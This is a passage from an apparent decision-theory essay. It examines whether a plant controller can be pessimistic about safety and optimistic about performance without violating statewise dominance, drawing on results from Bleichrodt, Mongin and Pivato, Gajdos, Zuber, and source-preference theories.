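The split agent happens to score C correctly because the distribution that is worst for C's safety, which gives state 1 a chance of 0.2, is also the best for its performance, so the agent uses the same distribution for both values. It scores options incorrectly when the two values rise and fall together, as they do in the control software. The doubly pessimistic agent scores those options correctly but makes errors when the values move in opposite directions.

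For two pessimistic scores, the general relation is

- min E[safety] + min E[performance] ≤ min E[safety + performance]

where each minimum is over the whole prior set. The two sides are equal only when a single distribution is worst for both values. Otherwise the left side is too low, and the shortfall (60 units for C) is the value of the hedge that the agent has missed.

Overall maxmin never violates statewise dominance. Suppose X has a higher total than Y in every state, and take the distribution that gives X its lowest expected total. Y's expected total under that distribution is lower than X's, and Y's minimum is no higher than that, so X gets the higher score. This argument requires a single total in each state. It fails for the doubly pessimistic agent because there may be no single distribution that produces the agent's score for X.

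Engineers who optimise designs under uncertainty face the same choice. When a design has several objectives, such as quality and cost, its "worst case" is not obvious, as *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) points out. A common answer, which that paper credits to Kuroiwa and Lee, is to find the worst case for each objective separately. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) also describes an alternative, which combines the objectives into one number before finding the worst case. Only the alternative would give C its full 100. In finance, *Hedging Ambiguity with Pro-Social Preferences* (Heal and Lucchetta, 2026) applies both maxmin and the smooth model to investors who care about social impact as well as profit. When profits are ambiguous and social returns less so, the social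 returns act as a hedge, and the investors demand a lower return from ambiguous assets.

People make similar mistakes with known probabilities. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, discuss an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Rabin and Weizsäcker later took up, in which people made two choices that both counted towards their pay:

- a sure gain of $2.40, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $10
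- a sure loss of $7.50, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $10

At least 28 per cent of participants took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 75 per cent chance of losing $7.60 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $2.40. The two rejected options together give the same chances of losing $7.50 and gaining $2.50, which is ten cents better in each case. These participants avoided risk when choosing between gains but accepted it when choosing between losses, and they seem not to have considered the two choices together.

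Ke and Zhang prove that an agent that treats sources of income this way respects dominance only if its choices amount to maximising the expected utility of total income. Such an agent finds the sure amount it would accept in place of each source's income, then adds these amounts. Their proof uses a hedge like C. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sources pays $100. The total is certain, so the two half-chances of $100 must together be worth $100. An agent with the same attitude to both sources must then value each half-chance at exactly $50, so it cannot be cautious about either.

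### What the axioms of separate scoring allow

Separate scoring leads to these mistakes, but it can satisfy a respectable list of axioms. In *Additive Utility in Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Schmidt and Zank (2009) identified the preferences that produce it, using Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and use decision weights in place of probabilities.

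When an outcome has two attributes, such as salary and free time, the theory allows two formulas. Write xⱼ and yⱼ for the amounts of the two attributes in state j, and U₁ and U₂ for their utilities:

- holistic score = the sum, over states, of πⱼ × [U₁(xⱼ) + U₂(yⱼ)]
- attribute-specific score = the sum, over states, of π₁ⱼ × U₁(xⱼ) + π₂ⱼ × U₂(yⱼ)

The decision weights, written π, come from a weighting function W, which assigns every event a number from 0 to 1. For gains, a state's weight is the W of that state and all better states, minus the W of the better states. For losses, a second weighting function gives the weights in the same way, with worse states in place of better ones. Under the attribute-specific formula, each attribute has its own reference point, weighting functions and ranking of the states from best to worst.

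The split agent is the special case of this formula in which W for gains is 0.2 for each single state when the attribute is safety, and 0.8 when it is performance. The better state for safety then gets a weight of 0.2 and the worse state gets 0.8, which is maxmin. For performance the weights are reversed, which is maxmax. For losses, the two values of W are swapped.

According to Bleichrodt and colleagues' Theorem 1, an agent uses the attribute-specific formula exactly when its preferences satisfy six axioms:

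- *Weak ordering*: the agent can compare any two prospects, and its rankings never form a circle.
- *Continuity*: small changes in outcomes do not make its preferences jump.
- *Solvability*: for any two prospects, some change to one attribute in one state of the first makes the agent indifferent between them.
- *Trade-off consistency*: the agent judges the size of an improvement by what it would exactly offset, and these judgements do not contradict one another.
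- *Weak separability*: the agent's ranking of prospects for one attribute does not depend on what it stands to get of the other.
- *Outcome monotonicity*: having more of an attribute in some state, and no less of it in any other, is better.

The split agent satisfies all six axioms, including outcome monotonicity, and still chooses B over A. This is possible because outcome monotonicity applies only within each attribute. It requires the agent to prefer 101 units of safety in state 1 to 100 units, if nothing else changes. But A has more safety than B and less performance, so the axiom doesn't apply to the choice between them. Statewise dominance does apply, because it compares whole outcomes.

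Weak separability rules out hedging between values. Suppose a doubly pessimistic agent has no performance at stake and must choose between a sure 30 units of safety and 100 units of safety in state 1 only. It scores these at 30 and 20 and takes the sure amount. Now suppose the agent will also get 100 units of performance if state 2 occurs. The risky safety option would then guarantee a total of 100, while the sure one would give 30 in state 1 and 130 in state 2. An overall maxmin agent would switch to the risky option, which it scores at 100 against 50, but weak separability forbids the switch.

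Bleichrodt and colleagues illustrate the two formulas with a researcher who has a job offer in another town and does not know whether her husband will find work there. If he does, they will earn $80,000 a year between them, but she will have only 15 hours a week for research, because she will take over some of his work at home. If he does not, they will earn $40,000 and she will have 30 hours. They now earn $50,000 and she has 20 hours. She would prefer the new job if he finds work, but not otherwise.

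Under the holistic formula, the offer is a gain if he finds work and a loss if he doesn't, and she weights both income and research time accordingly. Under the attribute-specific formula, if he finds work, there is a gain in income and a loss in research time, and if he doesn't, the reverse. Each attribute partly makes up for the other, as in C.

To show that the difference does not depend on loss aversion, Bleichrodt and colleagues lower the reference point to $30,000 and 10 hours, so that everything in the offer is a gain. They also give both attributes the same weighting function. The two formulas then agree only if

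- W(he finds work) + W(he does not) = 1

The formulas agree in general only if the W values of every event and its opposite sum to 1, so W must be an ordinary probability and the agent must maximise expected utility. If W is 0.2 for both events, the sum is 0.4, which is 0.6 short. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the attribute-specific score is too low by 0.6 times the difference in utility between 30 and 15 hours of research. Multiplying C's 100 units by the same 0.6 gives the missing 60.

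Bleichrodt and colleagues use the attribute-specific formula to describe how people choose, and they consider it most plausible for complex choices with many attributes. They also cite evidence that people depart further from expected utility when outcomes arouse strong feelings, as health or environmental outcomes may. People may therefore weight risks to the environment differently from risks to a budget. This makes the split agent psychologically realistic, but a designer still needs a reason to want an agent that chooses this way.

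### Could the agent reasonably ignore dominance?

Most theories of ambiguity include statewise dominance as an axiom. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025), for example, keeps it even for agents that find ambiguity costly to perceive. *Ever since Ellsberg* treats violations of a closely related principle as errors rather than expressions of an attitude to risk or ambiguity. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) presents a model that drops the requirement, and supports it with experiments in which people chose options that were worse state by state. It explains these choices by the difficulty people have in comparing options this way. The plant controller has no such difficulty with A and B, since it has only two totals to compare. An agent that faces millions of states may be unable to check them all, but that limit on its computing power is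 no reason to build the mistake into its preferences.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, give a reason to combine values within each state first. By their general theorem, an agent that departs from expected utility must choose between treating states as separable and treating values as separable. They argue that, other things equal, separability is most plausible for states, because two states can never both occur, so what happens in one cannot physically affect what happens in the other. But the plant's safety and performance in state 1 occur together, and one can make up for the other.

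An ambiguity-averse agent may be unable to accept everything this argument implies. Li and colleagues report that the argument persuaded Samuelson to accept a much stronger form of separability, which amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle. They also consider separability less convincing for ambiguous events than for known risks, and criticise the version of monotonicity that ambiguity theorists use when the outcome in a state is itself a lottery. But A and B yield fixed amounts in each state, so that criticism does not help the split agent.

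### What if safety and performance have no exchange rate?

A defender of the split agent could reply that safety and performance are too different to trade at a fixed rate. If the agent does not rank 101 units of safety above 100 units of performance, then A does not dominate B, and choosing B is not a mistake.

The split agent cannot use this defence as it stands, because it adds its two scores and so sets an exchange rate between safety and performance. Offered a sure 101 units of safety or a sure 100 units of performance, it takes the safety. To give up the exchange rate, it would have to stop adding. A would then score 21 for safety and 0 for performance, and B would score 0 and 80. Neither is better on both values, so the agent would have no preference between them. It would also be unable to decide whether to accept a short delay for slightly less danger.

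Even with a vague exchange rate between safety and performance, the split agent can choose an option it ranks worse in every state. Suppose it is sure only that a unit of safety is worth at least two thirds of a unit of performance. The improved version of A, with 159 units of safety in state 1 and 59 in state 2, is then worth at least 106 units of performance in state 1 and 39 in state 2. It beats B in both states at every rate the agent accepts, but if the agent still adds its scores one for one, it gives this prospect 79 and chooses B. Vagueness avoids this problem only if the agent accepts rates that value safety much less than performance, which a cautious designer is unlikely to want.

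Having no exchange rate also causes trouble when the odds are known. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate for trading them. The consumer has no preference between keeping what they have and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what they have and trading two apples for four oranges. A fair coin toss between these trades gives an expected gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would certainly like to have. Yet the consumer doesn't prefer either trade to keeping what they have.

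Lederman proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, under which an agent should not prefer one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This rules out preferring the coin toss to the present holdings. Lederman proves that, given plausible assumptions about which trades the agent cannot rank, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. He keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

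Suppose the split agent has no exchange rate at all between performance and safety but still prefers B to A. B yields either 100 units of performance or nothing, and the agent prefers neither outcome to any amount of safety that A might bring, so its preference for B violates Negative Dominance. To satisfy the axiom, the agent would have to give up that preference and, if Lederman is right, independence for known odds as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin agent gives up independence only for ambiguous prospects, and still maximises expected utility when it knows the odds.

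## Can any way of scoring values separately avoid this?

The split agent adds its scores for safety and performance, and as a result it chooses prospects that it ranks worse in every state. Combining the scores in some other way, such as multiplying them, is unlikely to avoid this. In *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, Mongin and Pivato (2015) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that ranks prospects value by value and also respects statewise dominance must maximise expected utility, with the same probabilities for every value.

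### Rows and columns

Mongin and Pivato describe each option as a grid of numbers. If the rows stand for values and the columns for states, the entry xᵢⱼ is the amount of value i that prospect X yields in state j. The plant's control software has this grid:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 0 |
| Performance | 6 | 0 |

Write X ≽ Y if the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The premises are:

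- *Complete ordering*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, and if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: for any Y, the set of all X with X ≽ Y and the set of all X with Y ≽ X are closed, so small changes never make a preference jump.
- *Row preferences*: for each value i there is an ordering ≽ᵢ of rows. If X and Y differ only in row i, then X ≽ Y exactly when (row i of X) ≽ᵢ (row i of Y).
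- *Column preferences*: for each state j there is an ordering ≽ʲ of columns. If X and Y differ only in column j, then X ≽ Y exactly when (column j of X) ≽ʲ (column j of Y).
- *Coordinate monotonicity*: if X and Y differ only in one entry, then X ≽ Y exactly when xᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢⱼ.
- *Invariant column preferences*: the ordering ≽ʲ is the same for every state.

Under row preferences, the agent can rank two safety rows without knowing which performance row goes with them. This premise holds for any rule that scores each value separately and then combines the scores so that a higher score always helps. When every grid of numbers is possible, row preferences amount to the weak separability that Bleichrodt and colleagues assume.

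The split agent satisfies every premise except those about columns. Suppose state 2 brings nothing. The agent then prefers 6 units of performance in state 1 to 10 units of safety in state 1, scoring them 4.8 and 2. But if state 2 brings 100 units of safety, the agent prefers the 10 units of safety in state 1, by 28 to 24.8, because state 1 is now the worse state for safety and its weight for safety has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent's ranking of outcomes in state 1 therefore depends on what would have happened in state 2.

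An agent that respects statewise dominance cannot do this, given continuity and coordinate monotonicity. Suppose X and Y differ only in state 1, and the agent ranks X's outcome there above Y's. If X had slightly more safety in state 2, it would be better than Y in every state, so the agent would have to prefer it. This is true however small the addition is, so by continuity X must be at least as good as Y without it. The same argument applies to a version of X with slightly less safety in state 1, as long as its outcome there is still better than Y's. By coordinate monotonicity, X is better than that version, so X must be strictly better than Y.

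The remaining premises concern which grids are possible. There must be finitely many values and states, with at least two of each. The set of possible grids must be open, so that each entry can vary a little while the others stay fixed. It must also be connected, meaning that a continuous path of possible grids links any two of them. It must stay connected when one entry is held constant or when only equally good grids are allowed. The same outcomes must be possible in every state. All these conditions hold if the entries can be any numbers.

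### What follows from the premises

Mongin and Pivato's Proposition 1 uses every premise except invariance and the requirement that the same outcomes be possible in every state. It establishes that the agent ranks prospects by a sum with one term for each entry:

- U(X) = the sum, over all values i and states j, of uᵢⱼ(xᵢⱼ)

where each uᵢⱼ is continuous and increasing. The terms for one row, added together, give the ordering ≽ᵢ, and the terms for one column give ≽ʲ. If the set of possible grids is open but not connected in the ways described, the formula still holds in a neighbourhood of each prospect.

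Theorem 1 adds the two premises that Proposition 1 left out. An agent then satisfies continuity, coordinate monotonicity, row preferences and invariant column preferences exactly when it ranks prospects by

- W(X) = the sum, over states j, of pⱼ × [the sum, over values i, of uᵢ(xᵢⱼ)]

where the weights pⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The agent's preferences determine these weights uniquely, and the functions uᵢ up to a common unit and a separate zero for each. The formula is expected utility with pⱼ as the probability of state j. The agent also ranks the rows for each value i by the sum of pⱼ × uᵢ(xᵢⱼ), so it must use the same probabilities for safety as for performance.

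The proof relies on the overlap between rows and columns. A group of entries is separable if the agent's ranking of what goes into the group does not depend on the entries outside it. Row preferences make the two safety entries separable, and column preferences make the two entries for state 1 separable. These groups share one entry, safety in state 1. The economist W. M. Gorman had proved that when two separable groups overlap, their combination is separable too. Mongin and Pivato apply this result repeatedly to show that every group of entries is separable. An earlier theorem of Debreu's then shows that the ordering can be represented by a sum.

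Column preferences cover only one state at a time, so they allow Ellsberg's choices, in which the ranking of outcomes on red and black together depends on the yellow prize. Once every group is separable, the yellow prize cannot affect that ranking, so the sure-thing principle holds again.

The probabilities come from invariance, which requires the functions for state 1 to rank outcomes the same way as the functions for state 2. Two sums of this kind can rank outcomes identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The pⱼ are these multiples, scaled to add up to 1.

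The functions uᵢ may still differ. A controller could have a function that flattens sharply for safety and a straight one for performance, which would make it averse to risk about safety only. But this difference doesn't affect how it treats unknown probabilities. If it prefers betting on state 1 to betting on a fair coin when the prize is performance, it must have the same preference when the prize is safety.

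In Mongin and Pivato's main application of the theorem, the rows are individuals, the entries are utilities, and the ordering belongs to a social observer. Row preferences then express the Pareto principle, which requires society to follow any preference that all its members share. Mongin and Pivato do not apply the theorem to the values of a single agent. The proof works whatever the rows stand for, so it extends to values, but the reasons for accepting a premise about individuals may not apply to values.

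Applied to individuals, Mongin and Pivato's theorem strengthens a result John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that the individuals and the observer all maximise expected utility, and showed that if the observer also follows the Pareto principle, the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Mongin and Pivato derive expected utility instead of assuming it. They call such findings ambivalent, because a reader can take the theorem as an argument for expected utility or as a reason to reject one of the theorem's premises.

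### Two maxmin agents with the same prior set

Society can combine the preferences of expected-utility maximisers who share the same probabilities simply by adding their expected utilities. One might expect the same of maxmin agents who share a prior set. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove that this fails, using a number k that measures an agent's attitude to an uncertain event. For two sure outcomes X and Y that the agent does not rank equally,

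- k = [score of (X in state 1, Y in state 2) + score of (Y in state 1, X in state 2) − score of X − score of Y] ÷ |score of X − score of Y|

An agent that is neutral towards uncertainty has a k of zero. In the plant, maxmin scores a 100-unit bet on either state at 20, so k is (20 + 20 − 100) ÷ 100 = −0.6. For maxmax, k is +0.6.

The proof has two steps, and each rules out a different design. First, Gajdos and colleagues consider outcomes that only one individual cares about. Society's ranking of these must match that individual's, so society must have the same k as every individual it gives any weight. This rules out the split agent, which would need a k of −0.6 for safety and +0.6 for performance. Second, they consider two outcomes that individuals rank in opposite ways but society ranks equally, such as 100 units of safety and 100 of performance. Society must then be indifferent about which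 outcome comes in which state, so prospect C from the last section (100 of safety in state 1, 100 of performance in state 2) and its mirror image should together score 200. An agent that is pessimistic about both values scores them at 40 each, or 80 together, and the shortfall disappears only if k is zero.

So if two individuals both count, both must be neutral towards uncertainty. Otherwise one of them is a dictator, meaning that society adopts that individual's preferences regardless of what the others want.

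Gajdos and colleagues give a similar example for the smooth model. In the plant example, an agent that uses the square-root φ for both values scores C at 45 + 45 = 90 and a sure 50 units of each value at 50 + 50 = 100. The sure option scores higher on each value, but both options give a total of 100 units in every state, so dominance requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) extends the impossibility to a much larger class of preferences, including maxmin and the smooth model. These preferences are complete and continuous, respect statewise dominance and satisfy independence when the odds are known. If society's preferences also belong to this class and follow the Pareto principle, and each individual has a preference between some two outcomes that leave everyone else indifferent, then all individuals must maximise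 expected utility with the same beliefs. Zuber needs no conditions about connected sets, because outcomes can be lotteries. Buchak's agents violate independence for known odds, so Zuber's result does not cover them. Mongin and Pivato's result does, because Buchak's theory respects statewise dominance.

### Relaxing the other premises

A designer who wants to keep both row and column preferences could try dropping another condition. Without continuity, safety can take absolute priority, with performance only breaking ties. Such an agent can be pessimistic about safety and optimistic about performance without violating dominance, but it would sacrifice any amount of performance for the slightest gain in safety. The conditions on possible grids fail when safety depends on one source of uncertainty and performance on another, because the entries then can't vary one at a time.

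Coordinate monotonicity fails for a rule that Gajdos and colleagues mention, which ranks a prospect by the lowest score that any individual gives it. The rule follows unanimous preferences, but they consider it unclear which other axioms it satisfies. It violates dominance when applied to the split agent's values instead of individuals. C scores 20 for safety and 80 for performance, so the rule gives it 20 and ranks it above a sure 10 units of each value. But in each state C yields none of one value, and the same rule ranks that outcome below 10 units of each.

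Giving up invariance lets the agent rank outcomes differently in different states. It could always give state 1 a weight of 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for performance, and reverse these weights for state 2. This agent scores the software at 6.8, as the split agent does. But it values a unit of performance as much as four units of safety in state 1, and a unit of safety as much as four units of performance in state 2. It would therefore choose 3 units of performance in state 1 and 3 of safety in state 2 (a score of 4.8) over 10 units of safety in state 1 and 10 of performance in state 2 (a score of 4). It also isn't reliably cautious, because it gives state 1 little weight for safety even when state 1 is the dangerous one. Proposition 1 does not use invariance, so no agent can become ambiguity-averse by giving it up.

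The remaining option is to give up completeness. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) study agents that prefer one prospect to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in their prior set. If neither prospect meets that test, the agents have no preference between them. If society's preferences take the same form, it can follow the Pareto principle and give every individual some weight, as long as the individuals' prior sets share at least one distribution. Society must then use only the shared distributions. For example, if the French government puts the chance of severe warming at 10 to 50 per cent and the British government at 40 to 60, a European decision-maker must stay between 40 and 50.

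Suppose a designer tries to make an agent more cautious about safety by having it use the range from 0.2 to 0.8 for safety but exactly 0.5 for performance. The only distribution the two share is 0.5, so the combined agent must use it for both values and loses the extra caution about safety.

More recent work has found narrower limits. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that society should also respect people's reluctance to judge. If nobody considers X at least as good as Y, society should not either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the chance of the first of two states between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. For each politician, some distribution in that range gives the reform an expected utility of 10, so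 neither judges the status quo at least as good, and by this principle society should not either. Yet the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when people's tastes differ enough, their principle lets society give weight to two or more individuals only if those individuals share a single probability distribution, not just a prior set.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, replaces the prior set with degrees of plausibility. Each distribution p carries a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and grows as p becomes less plausible. An agent considers X at least as good as Y if, for every p,

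- E_p[u(X)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(Y)]

Under the Pareto principle, society must ignore someone unless at least one distribution has zero penalty for everyone. Suppose the single most plausible chance of state 1 were 0.50 for performance and 0.49 for safety. The combined agent would then have to give one of those values no weight. Incompleteness therefore helps only when the values already share a most plausible distribution.

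### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many of these results depend on cases in which people agree for incompatible reasons. Philippe Mongin named this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 (Mongin 2015). His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and techniques to end it. The rest treasure the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that an organisation deciding whether to pay for it should give this agreement no weight.

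In the general case, one person thinks an event is likely and prefers outcome c to d, while another thinks it is unlikely and prefers d to c. Both would rather have c if the event happens and d if it doesn't than d if it happens and c if it doesn't. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, any two people who disagree about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree in this way in infinitely many cases.

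Mongin argues against following such agreements on the grounds that an observer needs reasons for a preference, and the mere fact that people prefer something is not a reason. The observer must therefore rely on people's own reasons, which support no conclusion when they conflict. Mongin suspected that theories other than expected utility would produce similar cases. Kurata and Nakamura's example of the politicians is one, even though Ann and Bob share a prior set.

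The split agent's two scores can agree in the same spurious way. Consider a more careful design that acts only when both scores favour the same prospect:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Safety score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 safety, 100 performance | 20 safety, 0 performance | 20 | 80 |
| E | 50 safety, 79 performance | 10 safety, 79 performance | 18 | 79 |

D has the higher score for both safety and performance, but E has the higher total in each state, 129 against 120 and 89 against 20. The scores agree because the agent gives state 1 a chance of 0.2 when it scores E's safety and 0.8 when it scores D's performance. Adding the scores is therefore not the only source of the problem.

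### Do values have the claims that persons have?

We can respect a person by following their preferences about an uncertain prospect, even if someone else would judge the odds differently. Mongin considers several grounds for the Pareto principle, including that political decisions should come from the people, that consumers' tastes should count, and that people's welfare matters. He finds none of them sufficient even for people. They are weaker still for safety and performance, which have no votes, tastes or welfare. Values also have no beliefs. The plant controller has one body of evidence about the valves, and its designer added a separate attitude to that evidence for each value.

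In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome calls the Pareto principle a "hybrid" because it links individual preferences to the general good. He would link individual good to general good instead. Coordinate monotonicity already makes a similar link for values. It requires that more safety in any state is better if nothing else changes, but it does not require a separate attitude to uncertainty about safety.

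However, values sometimes represent people. If an explosion would harm the plant's neighbours while its owners receive the output, a separate score for safety might represent the neighbours' own attitude to unknown dangers. The case for row preferences is then as strong as the case for the Pareto principle, though it is open to Mongin's objection. Row preferences would also be useful in practice, because engineers could certify a safety ranking once and rely on it no matter how the performance forecasts changed.

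But rationality does not require row preferences, because an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can lack them. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the plant runs in only one of them. If a machine guard will also work in only one state, the agent wants it to work in the state where the plant runs, because a guard on an idle machine protects nobody. The agent's ranking of safety rows therefore depends on performance. Mongin and Pivato report a similar objection from demand theory, where separability rules out goods that complement or replace each other.

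### Giving up dominance, or giving up separate rankings

The split agent keeps row preferences and gives up dominance. Gajdos and colleagues show that society can do the same. If it drops a weak form of the sure-thing principle, it can satisfy the Pareto principle by scoring prospects with a weighted sum of the individuals' maxmin scores. They point out that society then has no settled ranking of what should happen in a given state, so it can't reason by dominance. If dominance is a standard for individuals, society doesn't meet it.

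The best-known reason to accept this drawback is fairness. Zuber cites Peter Diamond and others, who wanted society to care how evenly it distributes people's prospects as well as their outcomes. If only one of two patients can have a medicine, tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to the first. Yet whichever way the coin lands, one patient has the medicine and the other does not, so a society that ranks those two outcomes equally must, by dominance, be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the medicine to the first patient. This reason doesn't extend to the plant, because the controller owes no fair chance to safety or to performance. Without that reason, a designer has little to set against choosing E's 89 units over D's 20.

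Giving up row preferences is a smaller loss. Danan and colleagues suggest following unanimous preferences only between prospects whose possible outcomes everyone values the same way. This excludes spurious unanimity and allows society to use any distribution that is a weighted average of ones its members accept. In the warming example, the European decision-maker could use any chance from 10 to 60 per cent. Kurata and Nakamura add a matching rule: if all members share a prior set, society adopts exactly that set. If the same rules governed values, the controller would use the range from 0.2 to 0.8 for safety and performance together, and its designer could choose overall maxmin or some milder attitude.

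But the designer could not choose a different attitude for each value, even by keeping row preferences only for prospects that involve a single value. Nakamura calls the corresponding principle for individuals Liberalism, which says that society follows a person's preference when only that person is affected. A controller that was pessimistic when only safety was at stake and optimistic when only performance was at stake would again score equally good bets at 20 and 80, which violates dominance.

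## Can caution be attached to the source of uncertainty instead of the value?

The split agent violates dominance because it takes one attitude to the valves when safety depends on them and another when performance does. A designer could instead attach each attitude to a source of uncertainty. The controller might be pessimistic about its valves and optimistic about customer demand, whether safety or performance is at stake. If safety depends only on the valves and performance only on demand, this agent and the split agent give every prospect the same score, and neither violates statewise dominance.

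### Theories of source preference

Gutierrez and Kemel (2025), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, describe an investor who would rather bet on a domestic stock than on a foreign one, whether the bet is that the stock will rise or that it will fall. The investor can't believe that the domestic stock is more likely both to rise and to fall, so beliefs about likelihood don't explain both choices. A preference for known probabilities doesn't explain them either, because the probabilities are unknown for both stocks.

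Several theories explain such choices by giving the agent ordinary probabilities within each source of uncertainty and a separate attitude to each source. Chew and Sagi (2008) showed in *Small worlds* that, under weak conditions, an agent has a single probability distribution within each "small world" but need not have one across all of them. A small world is a self-contained group of events that the agent can compare with one another. They suggest reading ambiguity aversion as greater aversion to risk in one small world than in another. Ellsberg's players can then give red an even chance in both urns and still prefer to bet on the known urn.

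In Ergin and Gul's *A theory of subjective compound lotteries* (2009), an agent may prefer one gamble to another with the same prizes and probabilities because the two depend on different issues. The agent treats a prospect as a two-stage lottery. If the valves are the first stage and demand the second, the controller works out what the gamble on demand is worth in each state of the valves, then evaluates the resulting gamble on the valves, perhaps more cautiously. *Sources of Uncertainty and Subjective Prices* (Cappelli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2019) groups this theory with a 2006 model by Robert Nau and the smooth model, because all three arrange two sources of uncertainty in a hierarchy. In the smooth model, one source determines which probability distribution is right, and the other determines what happens under that distribution.

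Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, give conditions on preferences under which an agent has one probability distribution and one weighting function for each source. It then evaluates a bet that pays x if event E occurs, and something worse, y, if it does not, by

- score = w(P(E)) × u(x) + [1 − w(P(E))] × u(y)

where P is the agent's probability distribution for the source and w is its source function, which turns probabilities into weights. Their example is a manager who thinks that parts from a local and a foreign supplier are equally likely to fail, but prefers the local supplier because it is familiar. In the plant, the controller could give even odds to both states of the valves and to high and low demand. A source function that turns one half into 0.2 for the valves would score a 100-unit bet at 20, as maxmin does. One that turns one half into 0.8 for demand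 would score it at 80, as maxmax does.

The source function does not depend on what the prizes are. An agent that would rather bet on demand than on the valves when safety is at stake must therefore make the same choice when performance is at stake. Savage's postulate P4 requires this consistency, and the split agent violates it. Baillon and colleagues also assume that improving the outcome in one state, while changing nothing else, makes a prospect better unless the agent treats that state as irrelevant. Attitudes to sources therefore don't conflict with dominance.

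### Betting on temperatures and stocks

People seem to treat sources of uncertainty differently. In one experiment in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010), 62 students bet on the French stock index (the CAC40), the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a remote foreign location that differed for each student. All the bets concerned 31 May 2006, about three months ahead.

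The experimenters first had to separate what the students believed from how cautious they were. They looked for the temperature at which a student was equally willing to bet on a warmer or a colder day, and inferred that the student gave each a chance of one half. They split the two ranges in the same way, down to chances of one eighth. Next they found the sure amount each student considered as good as a chance of winning €1,000. They did this for events with subjective probabilities from one eighth to seven eighths and for lotteries with known odds. Half the students knew that one of them would be paid according to one randomly chosen answer. The rest made hypothetical choices.

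Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted a straight line to each source function. Their pessimism index is how far the line falls below 1 at probability 1, minus how far it lies above 0 at probability 0. Their insensitivity index is 1 minus the slope, so it is high when weights respond little to changes in probability. Both indexes are zero for an expected-utility maximiser. The table gives the indexes for the average choices of the students who could be paid.

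| Source | Pessimism | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| Paris temperature | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| CAC40 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Pessimism differed significantly between the sources, but insensitivity did not. One student had a pessimism index of 0.12 for the temperature in Paris and 0.55 for the temperature abroad. Students who were pessimistic about known odds also tended to be pessimistic about every other source, with correlations of about 0.8, so caution partly depended on the person. Among the students who made hypothetical choices, the source functions did not differ significantly.

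Gutierrez and Kemel reanalysed the temperature data and ran two new studies. In one, 94 people bet on the approval ratings of Emmanuel Macron and Donald Trump, and in the other, 201 people bet on temperatures in Paris and Belgrade. On average, people preferred the more familiar source, but a substantial share preferred the less familiar one. The prizes in all these studies were money, so the results show that caution can change even when the value at stake stays the same, but not whether people would also be more cautious about one value than another.

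### Scoring each source and adding up

The theories so far mostly compare bets on one source with bets on another. A plant controller must also evaluate prospects that depend on several sources at once. Cappelli and colleagues divide such a prospect into one part for each source and evaluate it in three steps:

1. *Certainty equivalents*: for each part, the agent finds the sure amount that it considers equally good, using its attitude to that source.
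2. *Conversion rates*: it converts these amounts into the units of one chosen source.
3. *Aggregation*: it combines the converted amounts into a single score, for example by adding them.

Suppose a prospect yields 100 units of safety if the valves suit the software and 100 units of performance if demand is high. If the agent applies maxmin to the valves and maxmax to demand, the certainty equivalents are 20 for safety and 80 for performance. The two values convert one for one, so the total score is 100.

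A conversion rate compares sure outcomes, so it doesn't reflect caution. Cappelli and colleagues imagine a policymaker who considers 100 certain deaths from a terrorist attack as bad as 1,000 certain deaths from seasonal flu. They also use the distinction between caution and conversion rates to explain why investors hold too few foreign assets. An investor may be wary of the foreign market, which lowers the certainty equivalent of assets there, or may value even a sure payment in foreign currency less, which lowers the conversion rate. In the plant, where safety comes from one source and performance from the other, the conversion rate is the exchange rate between the two values.

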